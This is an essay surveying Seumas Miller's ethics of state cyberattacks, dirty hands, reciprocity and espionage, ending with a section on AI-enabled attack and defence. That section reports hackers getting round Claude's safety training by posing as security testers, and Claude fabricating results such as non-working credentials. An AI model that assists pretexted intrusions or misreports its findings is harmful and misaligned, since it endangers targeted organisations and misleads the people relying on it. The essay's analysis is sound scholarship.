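# Seumas Miller on the ethics of cyberwarfare and cyber security

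## Whether state cyberattacks are war, crime or covert action

Seumas Miller is a professor of philosophy at Charles Sturt University in Canberra who writes on the ethics of policing, war, intelligence work and computer security. He also holds research posts at Oxford and Delft, according to a profile by HCSS, a Dutch think tank. Charles Sturt University's *Exploring Ethics in a Complex World* (2025) credits him with 22 books, more than 250 articles and membership of the expert group that advised an international commission on military AI. Much of his earlier work concerns when police and soldiers may use lethal force, so he came to cyberattacks knowing both the ethics of war and the ethics of law enforcement, neither of which he thinks fits them well.

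Miller and the computer scientist Terry Bossomaier argue that most cyberattacks one state makes on another for political reasons, outside an ordinary shooting war, are a new form of covert political action, an old practice in which a state does harm for political ends and denies it. They call this new form covert political cyberaction. In their view, these attacks are not acts of war and not necessarily crimes. Miller first made the argument in "Cyber-attacks and 'Dirty Hands'", a chapter of *Binary Bullets* (2016), a collection of essays on the ethics of cyberwarfare. He and Bossomaier revised it for *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility* (2024).

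Whether a state cyberattack is classed as war or crime affects how the victim can respond. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows a state that suffers an armed attack to defend itself with armed force, whereas the victim of a crime has to work through investigators and courts. The classification also affects businesses. Eoyang and Keitner point out in *Cybercrime vs. Cyberwar* (2021) that after the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, insurers refused to pay for some of the losses because their policies excluded war.

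### The rival answers

The most popular legal test is based on effects. In the *Tallinn Manual* (2013, with a second edition in 2017), an international group of experts tried to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. By the manual's test, a cyber operation counts as an attack under the law of armed conflict if one could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The philosopher Christopher Eberle has defended a broadly similar threshold. Michael Schmitt, who edited the manual, reported that the experts all counted operations causing physical damage or injury as uses of force, but reached no consensus on operations that cause neither.

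Pearsall (2025), a lawyer and reserve officer in the US Army's legal corps, rejects the effects test in *Keyboard Warriors*. He objects that malware can achieve what a bombing raid would without hurting anyone, and that spyware and ransomware can threaten a country's security without breaking anything. He would borrow the rules for electronic warfare, such as radar jamming. On that model, protecting one's own systems is not armed force, but a harmful cyberattack in support of a conventional attack is. For a cyberattack on its own, he asks whether it directly and intentionally harms the victim's military capacity. He also keeps the International Court of Justice's distinction in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), under which only a grave use of armed force (an "armed attack") permits armed self-defence. For instance, the US could not have replied with cruise missiles when hackers with apparent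 links to Iran flooded American banks with traffic in 2012, an episode Pearsall compares to a bank robbery.

Eoyang and Keitner argue that most hostile activity online is essentially criminal, even when states sponsor it. They worry largely about money and authority. If officials describe every intrusion in military language, the budget goes to the armed forces rather than to the police, who deal with fraud and theft that cost Americans at least $2.7 billion in 2018, by the FBI's estimate. They defend the law enforcement model of investigating, prosecuting and punishing offenders, but they concede that courts can punish individual hackers but generally not states, and that China and Russia have not joined the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime. They also grant that intelligence work occupies "an amorphous space" between war and crime, which is roughly where Miller places his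 own category.

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), Thomas Rid drew on Clausewitz to argue that an act of war must be violent, be a means of forcing an enemy to do one's will, and have a political purpose. He argued that no cyberattack had met all three conditions and that none would. He classified what people call cyberwar as sabotage, espionage or subversion carried out with better tools.

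### From malware to covert action

Miller and Bossomaier argue that names such as "nuclear war" refer to the dominant weapon, so a cyberwar ought to be a war in which cyberweapons dominate. They call an autonomous armed drone a hard cyberweapon because it depends on computing and kills people directly, but a war fought with drones would still be a physical war with newer hardware. Malware is a soft cyberweapon. It destroys, steals or blocks data, or disrupts data processing, and any deaths follow indirectly, as when a power grid fails in winter. A true cyberwar would be fought mainly with soft cyberweapons. Miller and Bossomaier find this idea coherent but see no example of it. Conflicts in which malware was the main weapon have not involved large-scale killing or the seizure of territory. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine included many cyberattacks but was still fought mainly with conventional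 weapons such as shells and tanks.

Someone who held the Tallinn view could stop here. Miller and Bossomaier don't, because they count four kinds of harm:

- physical or psychological harm to people
- damage to buildings, hardware and other objects, or to the natural environment that people depend on
- damage to software and data, which they take from the philosopher Randall Dipert
- damage to institutions, such as a major breach of confidentiality at a security agency

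They argue that damage to data or institutions might in principle be bad enough to justify war, even if few people were hurt and little was broken. Less severe damage might justify a harmful response short of war, such as sanctions or a cyberattack in return. One of their examples is an attack that deliberately stops a government from providing welfare for a long period, causing severe hardship for large parts of the population but no deaths. A purely physical test would have to treat this attack as nothing like war, but they reach no verdict on it.

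This step conflates whether an attack is an act of war with whether it would justify going to war. The four harms bear mainly on justification. Finlay (2018), in *Just War, Cyber War, and the Concept of Violence*, separates the two questions. He treats cyberattacks as a possible just cause for armed force and moves the discussion away from the word "war".

The same mixture appears in what Miller and Bossomaier say about nuclear powers. They argue that if the US and China, or Russia and NATO, regarded a cyberattack as an act of war, the result could be a nuclear exchange. The threshold between them must therefore be very high, perhaps so high that no cyberattack could reach it. This is an argument about what states ought to treat as war, given the consequences of doing so. Oddly, it implies that the same malware, doing the same damage, could be an act of war between two small countries but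 something less between two nuclear powers. Miller and Bossomaier would presumably accept this, since they hold that any threshold depends on context.

Many serious cyberattacks therefore fall short of war. The law enforcement model does not fit them well either. Many are crimes under the law of the country they hit, but the attacking state's own law may permit them, international law is patchy and hard to enforce, and a state that hacks a rival to deter it is not enforcing any law. Covert political action describes these operations better because deniability helps states avoid war. During the Cold War, communist-controlled unions organised violent strikes in France and Italy with Moscow's help, and the CIA secretly paid their opponents. Each side could hurt the other, deny involvement, and avoid a war that might have gone nuclear. Cyberattacks serve the same purpose, and they are easier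 to deny than most government actions.

### Proving who did it

Cyberattacks are easy to deny because of the attribution problem, the difficulty of showing who carried out an attack. Hostile traffic looks much like harmless traffic and reaches its target by indirect routes, and a victim may mistake an attack for a malfunction. Miller and Bossomaier acknowledge that improvements in computer forensics ease the problem, but they don't think forensics can solve it, because attribution resembles ordinary detective work. Investigators have to establish who had the motive, ability and opportunity. They also need testimony and physical evidence, including traces on machines, and have to judge whether the whole account is coherent.

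Investigators often can't search the premises of a foreign state suspected of a cyberattack. In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced a long series of thefts to the headquarters of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The US could not send a team there to interview the staff and seize the computers, because China could refuse entry on grounds of sovereignty and also deny the thefts.

Governments can sometimes identify attackers without that access. In May 2019 Israel traced a Hamas cyberattack to a building in Gaza and bombed it, which Pearsall counts as the first time a state answered hacking with conventional force. American prosecutors publish detailed charges against named foreign hackers, including some who work for governments. Eoyang and Keitner add that proving a case in public can mean exposing the intelligence sources behind it. A government may therefore be quite sure who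 attacked it but unable or unwilling to show how it knows, which leaves the attacker room to deny responsibility.

Some denials are barely meant to convince. In an interview quoted in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, Vladimir Putin praised the 2016 leak of documents hacked from the US Democratic Party as a "public good" and said the Russian state was not behind it. Cases like this suggest a friendly amendment to Miller's account, which ties covert action to *credible* denial, something better forensics will make harder. The US legal definition, as quoted by Pearsall, requires only that the government intend its role to stay hidden or unacknowledged. A state can keep refusing to acknowledge an operation long after its role is widely known.

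### Estonia, Stuxnet and Operation Orchard

Three attacks recur throughout this literature. In a review of *Binary Bullets*, Sands lists these three and the Chinese thefts that Mandiant documented as the four cases that dominate the volume.

Estonia angered Russia in April 2007 by moving a Soviet war memorial. For about three weeks afterwards, floods of traffic knocked out the websites of its government, banks, police and broadcasters. Miller and Bossomaier think this fell short of war. The attack killed nobody and destroyed no property, technicians unblocked the networks fairly quickly, Russia denied responsibility, and NATO, to which Estonia belongs, did not declare war. The lack of physical harm is the most important of these reasons. NATO's restraint is weaker evidence, since an alliance can have good reasons to overlook an act of war. Pearsall thinks the episode was arguably an armed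 attack because it harmed Estonian military capacity, but the targets he lists are nearly all civilian. His point about the scale of the disruption is stronger. Estonia's defence ministry made a similar point at the time, asking why an attack by computer should be called something else if it has the same result as a missile strike on an airport. Miller can take that complaint seriously without calling the attack war, because he counts institutional damage as a harm in its own right.

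Stuxnet is harder to classify. This malware, generally believed to be American and Israeli, got into Iran's nuclear programme. Pearsall says that by the time the Iranians found it in 2010, it had ruined about 20 percent of their centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. He concludes that it was probably armed force. Miller and Bossomaier describe it as a disruption of computer infrastructure and class it as a covert political cyberattack. Yet centrifuges are physical objects, and wrecking them ought to meet the Tallinn test. The covert classification must therefore rest on the fact that nobody died and no state has ever claimed the attack, since it can't rest on an absence of physical damage. The worm also spread well beyond Iran and shut down computers in India and Indonesia. Miller and Bossomaier say neither country should have thought itself at war. They would judge differently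 if a state knowingly released malware that disabled hospitals in neutral countries and caused substantial loss of life.

In Operation Orchard, on 6 September 2007, Israeli jets bombed a secret nuclear reactor in Syria after something had blinded the Syrian air defences. For Miller and Bossomaier this was presumably an act of war because of the bombing, since the cyberattack served only to let the planes through. But it is uncertain whether there was a cyberattack. Pearsall notes that electromagnetic deception could have given the air defences the same false picture of the sky. In that case the raid would still be an act of war, but it would not help us classify cyberattacks.

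Sands, writing after the 2016 volume appeared, still called the Orchard raid "alleged". An attack that the state responsible does not acknowledge, and that leads to no wider war, has achieved what covert action is meant to achieve. If deniability defines covert action, Orchard arguably counts, even though it involved bombing.

### Theft and espionage

Covert political cyberaction also includes some spying, and Miller and Bossomaier distinguish cyberespionage from other kinds of cybertheft. Cybertheft is the taking of data or other intellectual property. It need not damage anything, since the owner usually keeps a copy. A logic bomb, by contrast, can destroy data without giving the attacker possession of it. In cyberespionage, the thief has a political or military purpose and uses a computer to take material that is reasonably regarded as confidential on national security grounds. If the material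 is commercially confidential and the purpose is commercial, the theft is industrial espionage.

The design files for the F-35 fighter, which Chinese hackers evidently stole, were both trade secrets and military secrets, because a commercial company developed the plane for the exclusive use of the US and its allies. The distinction between the two kinds of secret matters for what a state may do in reply, since theft that only helps a foreign company compete might not threaten national security.

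Espionage fits the category of covert action less well than sabotage does. When it emerged that the US had spied on Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, relations soured but neither country came close to war. States don't have to deny spying to avoid fighting over it, so the main reason for treating sabotage as covert action doesn't apply to spying. The US statute excludes intelligence gathering from its definition, as does David Perry, whose work on the ethics of covert action Miller and Bossomaier draw on. They think Perry's exclusion is hard to explain when he includes lies and propaganda, but they admit that their own boundary is partly stipulated.

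### How well the category holds

Miller's account is mostly consistent with Rid's on the facts. In Rid's terms, Stuxnet was sabotage, the F-35 theft was espionage, and a leak meant to sway an election is subversion. Miller can call all of them covert political cyberaction without disputing what Rid says happened. They disagree about whether war requires violence. Rid defines war as violent, so an attack that erased a country's financial records but injured nobody could never qualify, whereas Miller leaves open the possibility that damage to data and institutions could amount to war. That disagreement is so far theoretical, and the difference between their labels matters more in practice. "Sabotage" describes what the attacker did, while "covert political cyberaction" indicates that a state acted for a political purpose and denied it, which one needs to know to ask whether the government was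 entitled to act.

Like Miller, other writers have looked to secret services for a model. A Cato Institute policy analysis from 2019 described cyberspace as a domain of political warfare and a world of spies. In the roundtable *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, political scientists debated whether their field should build on the literature about secrecy, covert action and subversion instead of that on deterrence. *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions* (Henschke, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents intelligence operations as a third option for leaders who find diplomacy inadequate and war a terrible idea. Miller's main contribution is the demand for moral principles to go with this model.

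Attacks on Ukrainian power supplies during the war put the most strain on Miller's category of covert political cyberaction. Miller and Bossomaier allow that such an attack can be an act of cyberwar, because it destroys infrastructure and kills people, and terrorism, because it targets civilians. If Russia credibly denies the attack, it can also be covert political cyberaction. Overlap is not in itself a flaw. CSIS's *Thresholds for Cyberwar* starts from the premise that crime, espionage, attack and political action often overlap online, and treats this as a reason to define each more carefully.

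But later in the same chapter Miller and Bossomaier contradict this by describing covert political cyberaction as "more or less" by definition short of war. If covert action has to stop short of war, an attack on the grid during an invasion isn't covert action, even if Moscow denies it. The contradiction goes away if "short of war" describes what these operations usually aim at, which is how the two put it elsewhere. Denial then helps to prevent a war in peacetime, but in Ukraine, where the war is already under way, it can only hide a breach of the laws of war. They mostly leave out attacks on military targets in wartime, which they treat as clandestine operations within the war, so the hacking of a satellite network that cut Ukrainian military communications around the start of the 2022 invasion would probably not count as covert action.

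Calling a covert attack terrorism raises a further problem, because terrorists normally want people to know who was responsible. Miller and Bossomaier answer with the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a Russian who had spied for a foreign state, and his daughter Yulia. Russia denied responsibility but arguably still sent its citizens a message about what happens to spies. A blackout in Ukraine can work in the same way, because Ukrainians can guess who caused it without being told. But a denial that the victims see through is hardly credible, and credible denial was the condition for calling the attack covert. Miller can keep all three labels here only if refusing to acknowledge the attack is enough to make it covert.

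## When a covert cyberattack can be justified

Covert action has traditionally included assassination, sabotage, theft and lies, which people normally regard as immoral and which usually break the law somewhere. Miller and Bossomaier therefore think that only the greater good it serves can justify covert political cyberaction. That good has to be national security. The national interest isn't enough, because a government might think it has an interest in subjugating its neighbour.

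### Dirty hands

Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. Michael Walzer made it a standard topic with "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), in which he imagined a politician deciding whether to have a captured rebel leader tortured. The rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city. The politician believes torture is wrong but orders it anyway to save lives. In Walzer's view, he may have done the right thing, but he is still guilty of a wrong and ought to feel guilty. Miller keeps most of this view but doesn't assume that the act was right. On his account, a dirty act is wrong in itself and wrongs the person it seriously harms, whether or not it is justified once everything is weighed.

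An act can be dirty in three ways, and Miller and Bossomaier give a cyber example of each:

- It deliberately does serious harm to innocent people. A state that has suffered a lethal cyberattack hacks the control system of the attacker's dam, to deter another attack, and opens the floodgates on the villages downstream.
- It deliberately does serious harm to people who are at fault, but far more than their fault warrants. A state cuts another country's electricity in midwinter, putting lives at risk, to stop its agencies and companies from stealing secrets. Many citizens there support the thefts.
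- It breaks a morally justified law. The example here is the Stuxnet attack on Iran.

The last two examples are less clear than the first. Approving of the theft of trade secrets is a small fault, and a blackout would also harm children and others who never approved of it, so the power cut is dirty in the first way too. Stuxnet breached Iranian sovereignty, but so did the American operation to rescue hostages held in Iran, which Miller and Bossomaier say was covert but not dirty. A breach of sovereignty therefore can't be enough to make an operation dirty. Presumably the rescue was clean because Iran was seriously wronging the hostages, but a defender of Stuxnet could say that a secret weapons programme was also a serious wrong.

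### Why the rules of war and policing don't fit

Miller and Bossomaier don't think a covert cyberattack can be justified in the same way as a soldier's or police officer's use of force. Soldiers who follow just war theory, the moral principles on when states may start wars and how they may fight them, don't have dirty hands, and neither do police officers who use lawful force to arrest someone. But just war theory mainly concerns the defence of territory and independence, while covert action serves a wider range of security purposes. The theory also allows war only as a last resort, and the laws that express it require combatants to fight openly and without treachery, which covert operators can hardly do.

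The law enforcement model suggests that our own government should stop making these attacks and that courts should punish foreign officials who order them. Miller and Bossomaier would like international law to develop in that direction, but they think the policy is unworkable while nobody can enforce that law. They give the example of a criminal gang that attacks one country from another, whose government refuses to help bring the gang to justice. If the victim hacks the gang to deter it, the victim isn't obviously doing wrong, and the model can't explain why.

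They call this situation a "cyberstate of nature", after the philosophical idea of life without a common authority. Hobbes held that nothing is right or wrong in such a condition, and realists about international politics likewise place conflicts between states outside morality. Miller and Bossomaier disagree. They argue that Russia wasn't justified in attacking Estonia's networks merely because it thought the attack was in its interest, but that the US might be justified in responding in kind if frequent Chinese attacks threatened to wreck its infrastructure. These examples appeal to the reader's moral judgement and do little to refute realism, since a committed realist would reject both verdicts, although governments that are attacked usually object in moral terms.

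### Four principles and a power grid

Four principles found in both criminal law and just war theory still apply, in altered form. Suppose state B has used malware to cut power to part of state A in winter, and A is thinking of doing the same to B. Miller and Bossomaier use a case like this to discuss harm to civilians, but it is a useful test of all four principles.

A person acting in self-defence protects a life, and a state fighting a defensive war protects its territory or independence. Against cyberattacks, a state may also defend its infrastructure, or an institution such as an election. Commercial secrets might not qualify, but A's grid clearly does. B's attack is over, however, and self-defence concerns attacks that are under way or still to come. To claim self-defence, A therefore needs good reason to think that B will attack again.

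Necessity depends on the aim and requires using the least harmful means that would achieve it. A person who can safely run away shouldn't kill an attacker. Likewise, A shouldn't black out B if firewalls would keep the malware out, or, presumably, if A could disable the servers that B's hackers use. If nothing milder would work, necessity may permit a reply in kind. It may even permit a reply that does more harm than B did, because necessity depends on what it takes to stop B. Miller and Bossomaier mention escalation only in passing here, but it matters a great deal to A, since a reply that provokes a worse attack would fail to protect anyone.

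Proportionality requires that the harm an attack does not be excessive relative to the good it achieves. In cyber conflict the two are often hard to compare. A government might have to weigh cutting off foreign households' electricity against protecting the integrity of its own elections, and Miller and Bossomaier offer no method for doing so. The grid case is easier than most because the harms being compared are of the same kind. Even so, A would have to estimate how many future blackouts its attack would prevent, and it probably has little evidence for that estimate.

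The principle of discrimination, which forbids intentionally harming innocent people, changes the most. Malware spreads between connected machines, and civilians and armed forces often share infrastructure. Miller and Bossomaier admit that A could hardly attack B's grid without intending to harm innocent citizens. They argue that if A kept to the ordinary rule, it would have to put up with the attacks or go to war. They therefore relax the rule to let a state sometimes deliberately target innocent people with soft cyberweapons such as malware. But A has other options, such as imposing sanctions or attacking the networks of the unit responsible.

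A more serious problem is that Miller and Bossomaier describe soft cyberweapons as non-lethal when they relax the rule, but concede that a grid attack may kill people, and that most of the victims would be vulnerable and innocent, such as the sick and the very old. They suggest the best reply in a later discussion of wartime, where they say that intentionally harming innocent citizens by cyberattack might be justified if, for example, it didn't indirectly cause death or serious injury. If we treat that example as a condition, the effect of the attack matters, not the type of weapon. A could take down B's government websites, or perhaps cause a short outage in mild weather, but it couldn't cut off the heating in January.

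It is hard to call the deaths a side effect, even if A says it intends only the blackout and merely foresees them, because A wants B's population to suffer and some of them will die of that suffering. By contrast, a pilot who bombs a munitions factory may foresee that some people living nearby will die, but doesn't need them to suffer. The stricter reading is better, although it rules out the reprisal that the relaxed principle seemed meant to allow.

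Governments face this choice in practice. The Foreign Policy Centre's *The Ethics of Offensive Cyber Operations* raises the question of whether Britain should attack only an adversary's defence and security infrastructure, or follow the trend of targeting civilian infrastructure, as a "Moscow scenario" briefed to the press implied.

### Two kinds of reciprocity

Miller and Bossomaier add reciprocity to these four principles, though it is not normally part of just war theory or the law enforcement model. Reciprocity, as they use the term, makes what I owe you depend on how you have treated me, so I might have to tell the truth only to people who tell it to me. This differs from the Golden Rule, which asks everyone to treat everyone else by the same standard.

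Retrospective reciprocity allows A to make covert cyberattacks on B if B has made, or is making, unjustified cyberattacks on A. A's attacks must serve legitimate political purposes and national security, and they should be similar in kind to B's or at least proportionate. A may not start the exchange or use B's attack as a pretext for an illegitimate aim, but A's attacks need not be a last resort. Miller and Bossomaier expect the principle to deter some attacks and encourage others, without greatly reducing the total.

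Prospective reciprocity is stricter. It allows A to reply in kind only as a step towards an order under international law in which covert cyberattacks are rare or absent. A's attack has to deter future attacks and be likely to help create that order. A couldn't cut B's power just because B deserved it. A would also need to make something like an offer that both sides leave power grids alone and A stops when B does.

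This resembles the tit-for-tat strategy in game theory, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Miller and Bossomaier reject the usual assumption that the players are purely self-interested. In their view, each state has a joint responsibility with the others to create the lawful order, and at some point several of them will have to act together. They accept that the two kinds of reciprocity can conflict, and they don't think either should always take priority.

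Neither kind replaces the other four principles. Even if B's attack was plainly unjustified, A still has to consider what a winter blackout would do to people in B who had no part in that attack.

### Revenge or self-defence

One can object that retrospective reciprocity is not a separate justification for an attack. If A's attack would help to stop B's attacks, self-defence already covers it. If it wouldn't, it looks like revenge. Requiring the attack to serve a security purpose helps answer the charge of revenge, but it also brings the principle closer to self-defence.

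In *Espionage*, Miller argues that reciprocity can mitigate the wrong of harmful spying. Applied to cyberattacks, this would mean that B's past conduct weakens B's complaint if A has a good reason to attack, but isn't itself such a reason. Suppose A plants malware in B's military networks to gain leverage in a border dispute. B can hardly object if it has already done the same to A, even though A isn't defending itself against a cyberattack.

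But B's conduct weakens only its government's complaint. A hospital patient in B who depends on a ventilator hasn't attacked anyone, and she has as much reason to object to a blackout as if her government had never touched A's grid. So reciprocity can loosen the rules between governments and their agencies, but it doesn't support relaxing the principle of discrimination. Miller and Bossomaier also point out that a rule of revenge that might be permissible for one person could be disastrous if everyone adopted it, which is a good reason for states not to make retrospective reciprocity a general custom.

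### Striking back in secret

Prospective reciprocity is difficult to carry out in secret, because B can't respond to A's terms unless it knows that A struck back and why. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) explain in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* that theorists of coercion since Thomas Schelling have generally held that the target must know which behaviour brought on the penalty, and must expect the penalty to end if it changes that behaviour.

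Stuxnet did nearly the opposite. It was designed to stay hidden so that the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence. This worked for a time, and Iran shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired scientists. Vićić and colleagues show with a mathematical model that hidden sabotage can still lead a state to give up a project, because it makes the state doubt its own abilities while sanctions make the project costly to continue. The effect fades as the target comes to expect sabotage. Hidden sabotage wouldn't help A in any case, because A needs B to recognise the attack as a reprisal.

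A's best option is to make its attack covert but not clandestine. A clandestine operation keeps both the act and the actor secret, whereas the target of a covert one may notice the act and guess who did it. *#SorryNotSorry* (2021), an article on why states neither confirm nor deny cyber operations, argues that refusals to comment and "non-denial denials" make these operations considerably more useful than earlier research had appreciated. The target may still know who attacked it even if A says nothing in public. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) go further, arguing that plausible deniability "barely existed" even in its supposed heyday. A could also tell B privately what it had done and what would make it stop. These points give Miller a good reply, provided that an unacknowledged attack still counts as covert when nobody believes the denial.

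Even if B understood the message, it might not back down. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to imagine an attack in Somalia with American and Somali casualties. They randomly varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether it came from the Iranian army, from insurgents sponsored by Iran or from insurgents with no named sponsor. When the attack was more deniable, the cadets were more likely to choose to escalate, but they preferred less intense responses.

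The first finding partly reflects the scoring. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with a physical one, or struck Iran for what its insurgents had done. The cadets therefore had little room to escalate after an open armed attack by the Iranian army. The second finding is more useful here, although cadets don't decide national policy. If B reacted as the cadets did, a deniable reprisal probably wouldn't start a war, but it might not end the exchange either.

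A also has to be sure that B was responsible. Retaliation, unlike better firewalls, risks hitting the wrong state, and this risk grows when states retaliate repeatedly. Suppose, using invented figures that are not Miller's, that each round carries an independent 10 percent chance of blaming the wrong state. The chance of getting through ten rounds without a false reprisal is then about 35 percent (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). With a 5 percent chance of error per round, it is about 60 percent. A state that A hits by mistake has suffered an unjustified cyberattack, so retrospective reciprocity could entitle it to hit back.

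### Can norms come from practice?

George Lucas, a philosopher who taught military ethics at the US Naval Academy, puts more trust in what states work out for themselves. In *Ethics and Cyber Warfare* (2017) he argues that norms for cyber conflict emerge from practice. States protest some of each other's actions, tolerate others, and gradually accept certain limits, which philosophers and lawyers can then put into words. He thinks the makers of Stuxnet showed some of the restraint one would want, since they designed it to damage a very specific target.

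Miller can accept part of this, since he and Bossomaier say that reciprocity between states can become a convention or even a law. But they would judge the convention by its consequences, and state practice may produce a harmful one. Broeders, in *Cyber Intelligence and International Security*, notes that intelligence agencies, not militaries, are the most prominent security actors in cyberspace. Law and diplomacy have traditionally not addressed espionage, so the agencies work in a legal grey zone, which their own behaviour expands. If they keep attacking power grids and nobody stops them, the resulting norm may permit such attacks.

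Secrecy is a problem for Lucas too, because it is hard to find a norm in what states do if they won't say what they did or defend it in public. Miller's prospective principle at least gives us a standard for criticising the practice, though it leaves open how hostile states would reach an agreement.

### Spying

Miller and Bossomaier suggest that states could perhaps agree to stop attacking critical infrastructure but not to stop cyberespionage, which they class among the less harmful kinds of covert action. Cyberespionage is also not necessarily illegal under international law. One might add that a state would need spies to find out whether its rivals were keeping to the agreement.

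Miller treats the ethics of spying separately. Some philosophers have modelled a "just intelligence theory" on just war theory, with one set of principles for when to spy and another for how. In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis*, Miller (2021) regards this as a useful start but argues that the principles of war don't transfer very well. He revises discrimination, necessity and proportionality and adds reciprocity, and Henschke and Miller later add trust. He thinks spying often, but not always, involves dirty hands. Reciprocity is more persuasive here than for attacks on power grids, because a government that spies on another has little ground to complain when the other spies back, and stealing a document needn't endanger anyone's life.

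Cécile Fabre, a philosopher at Oxford, sets a different test. In *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, she argues that spying is justified, and sometimes required, but only as a means to thwart violations of fundamental moral rights. She allows hacking on the same terms if it is necessary, proportionate and effective. She and Miller would differ over spying on allies, such as the American spying on Angela Merkel. Miller would consider whether Germany was doing the same to the US, whereas Fabre would require the US to show that it was protecting somebody's fundamental rights, regardless of what Germany was doing.

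Reciprocity can't justify a state's collection of data on its own citizens, who haven't spied on anyone. Miller and Bossomaier consider the argument that threats from China and Russia justified the US National Security Agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden revealed. Lucas has defended a version of this argument as preventive self-defence. Miller and Bossomaier reply that even if the argument is sound, the programme was unlawful and lacked democratic consent, a point Lucas also stresses.

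### Offensive disinformation

Miller and Bossomaier also apply reciprocity to cognitive warfare, the attempt to change how a foreign population acts by changing how it thinks. In peacetime, they argue, a democracy under this kind of attack can probably manage by keeping the hostile state's propaganda off its own mass media and sending that state's population truthful counterarguments. It may aim disinformation only at people who share the blame, such as members of the hostile state's security agencies. Ordinary citizens who repeat their government's propaganda may be its victims, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart from those who know better. In a just war, a democracy may also deceive enemy civilians, for instance to undermine their confidence that their army can win, if the deception works, nothing less harmful would work as well, and the harm isn't out of proportion to the military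 or political aim. If the deception unintentionally causes civilian deaths, necessity and proportionality apply as they do to bombing. Deception intended to get innocent people killed would probably violate the principle of discrimination, and those who spread it would share responsibility for the deaths with the killers.

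## AI-enabled attack and defence under Miller's principles

Miller's most recent writing on AI deals with lethal weapons. In April 2025 he wrote a policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, for the international commission on military AI that he advised, and that October he expanded it into an article for the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* (Miller, 2025). The commission's *Strategic Guidance Report* (2025) gives the commissioners' views, so we can't treat it as a statement of his. In both of his texts he accepts some AI weapons that people supervise but rejects those that nobody can stop once they are running. He doesn't discuss hacking by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), so we can only infer his view of it from his principles.

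### Spying and code-breaking with Claude

In mid-September 2025 the American company Anthropic found that hackers were using its AI model, Claude, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, without setting out the evidence, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers got round its safety training by posing as security professionals who were testing defences. Claude also fabricated some results, reporting login details that didn't work and presenting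 public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its output.

Miller would probably class this campaign as part cyberespionage and part industrial espionage, because its targets included both government agencies and chemical manufacturers. Using AI doesn't change that classification, but it could affect attribution, since a company that runs the model can see the hackers' instructions, which a victim normally can't.

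Finding weaknesses can also protect people. HAWK is a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for an American government standard, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its advanced model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a small version of the scheme, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

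Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the American standards agency publishes such proposals so that outsiders will attack them. Miller would presumably think this attack needed no justification. Anthropic also told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, a month before publishing. Leiden University, where some of the designers work, acknowledged the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

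### Is a general-purpose model dual use?

Miller defines dual-use technology narrowly, as technology made to be beneficial that can also cause serious, large-scale harm through a single act of use. A general-purpose model that finds software flaws meets the first two conditions easily, since its makers meant it to be beneficial and others can use it for harm. Anthropic sells Claude for ordinary work, but the 2025 campaign shows that people can also use it for harm.

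The condition of serious, large-scale harm is less certainly met. The 2025 campaign succeeded against only a few of its targets. But Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, and some flaws affect millions of machines. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet. If this forecast is even roughly right, the harm would be large enough to meet the condition.

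The single-act condition is the hardest to apply. Miller and Bossomaier give the example of self-replicating programs that install themselves for a useful purpose but can also function as viruses. Someone releases such a program once and it spreads by itself. The hackers in 2025 had to approve one step after another, so their campaign was a series of acts. If an agent could run the whole campaign on one instruction, the same model would meet the condition it failed when people had to supervise each stage. Whether a model is dual use would then depend on how capable it is and how much it can do unsupervised, and could change with an update.

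Miller counts penetration-testing tools, which security staff use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, as dual use. A model that finds flaws does much the same job, and the 2025 hackers mostly had Claude operate standard testing tools that anyone can download. It would be odd to count the tools as dual use but not a system that can operate them for people who lack the skill.

However, Miller excludes the internet because it is infrastructure. Most people who use a general-purpose model want help with writing or programming, not hacking. Strict controls on the whole model would burden all of them, just as such controls on the internet would.

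For hacking, a model is more like a testing tool than like the internet, because it can supply the expertise for an attack, whereas the internet only carries it. A company can also refuse some requests or give some customers more access than others. It therefore seems most faithful to Miller's definition to classify the flaw-finding service as dual use, but not ordinary uses of the same model. This distinction would fail if users could easily get round the restrictions, as the 2025 hackers did by lying about who they were.

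### The villain and his dogs

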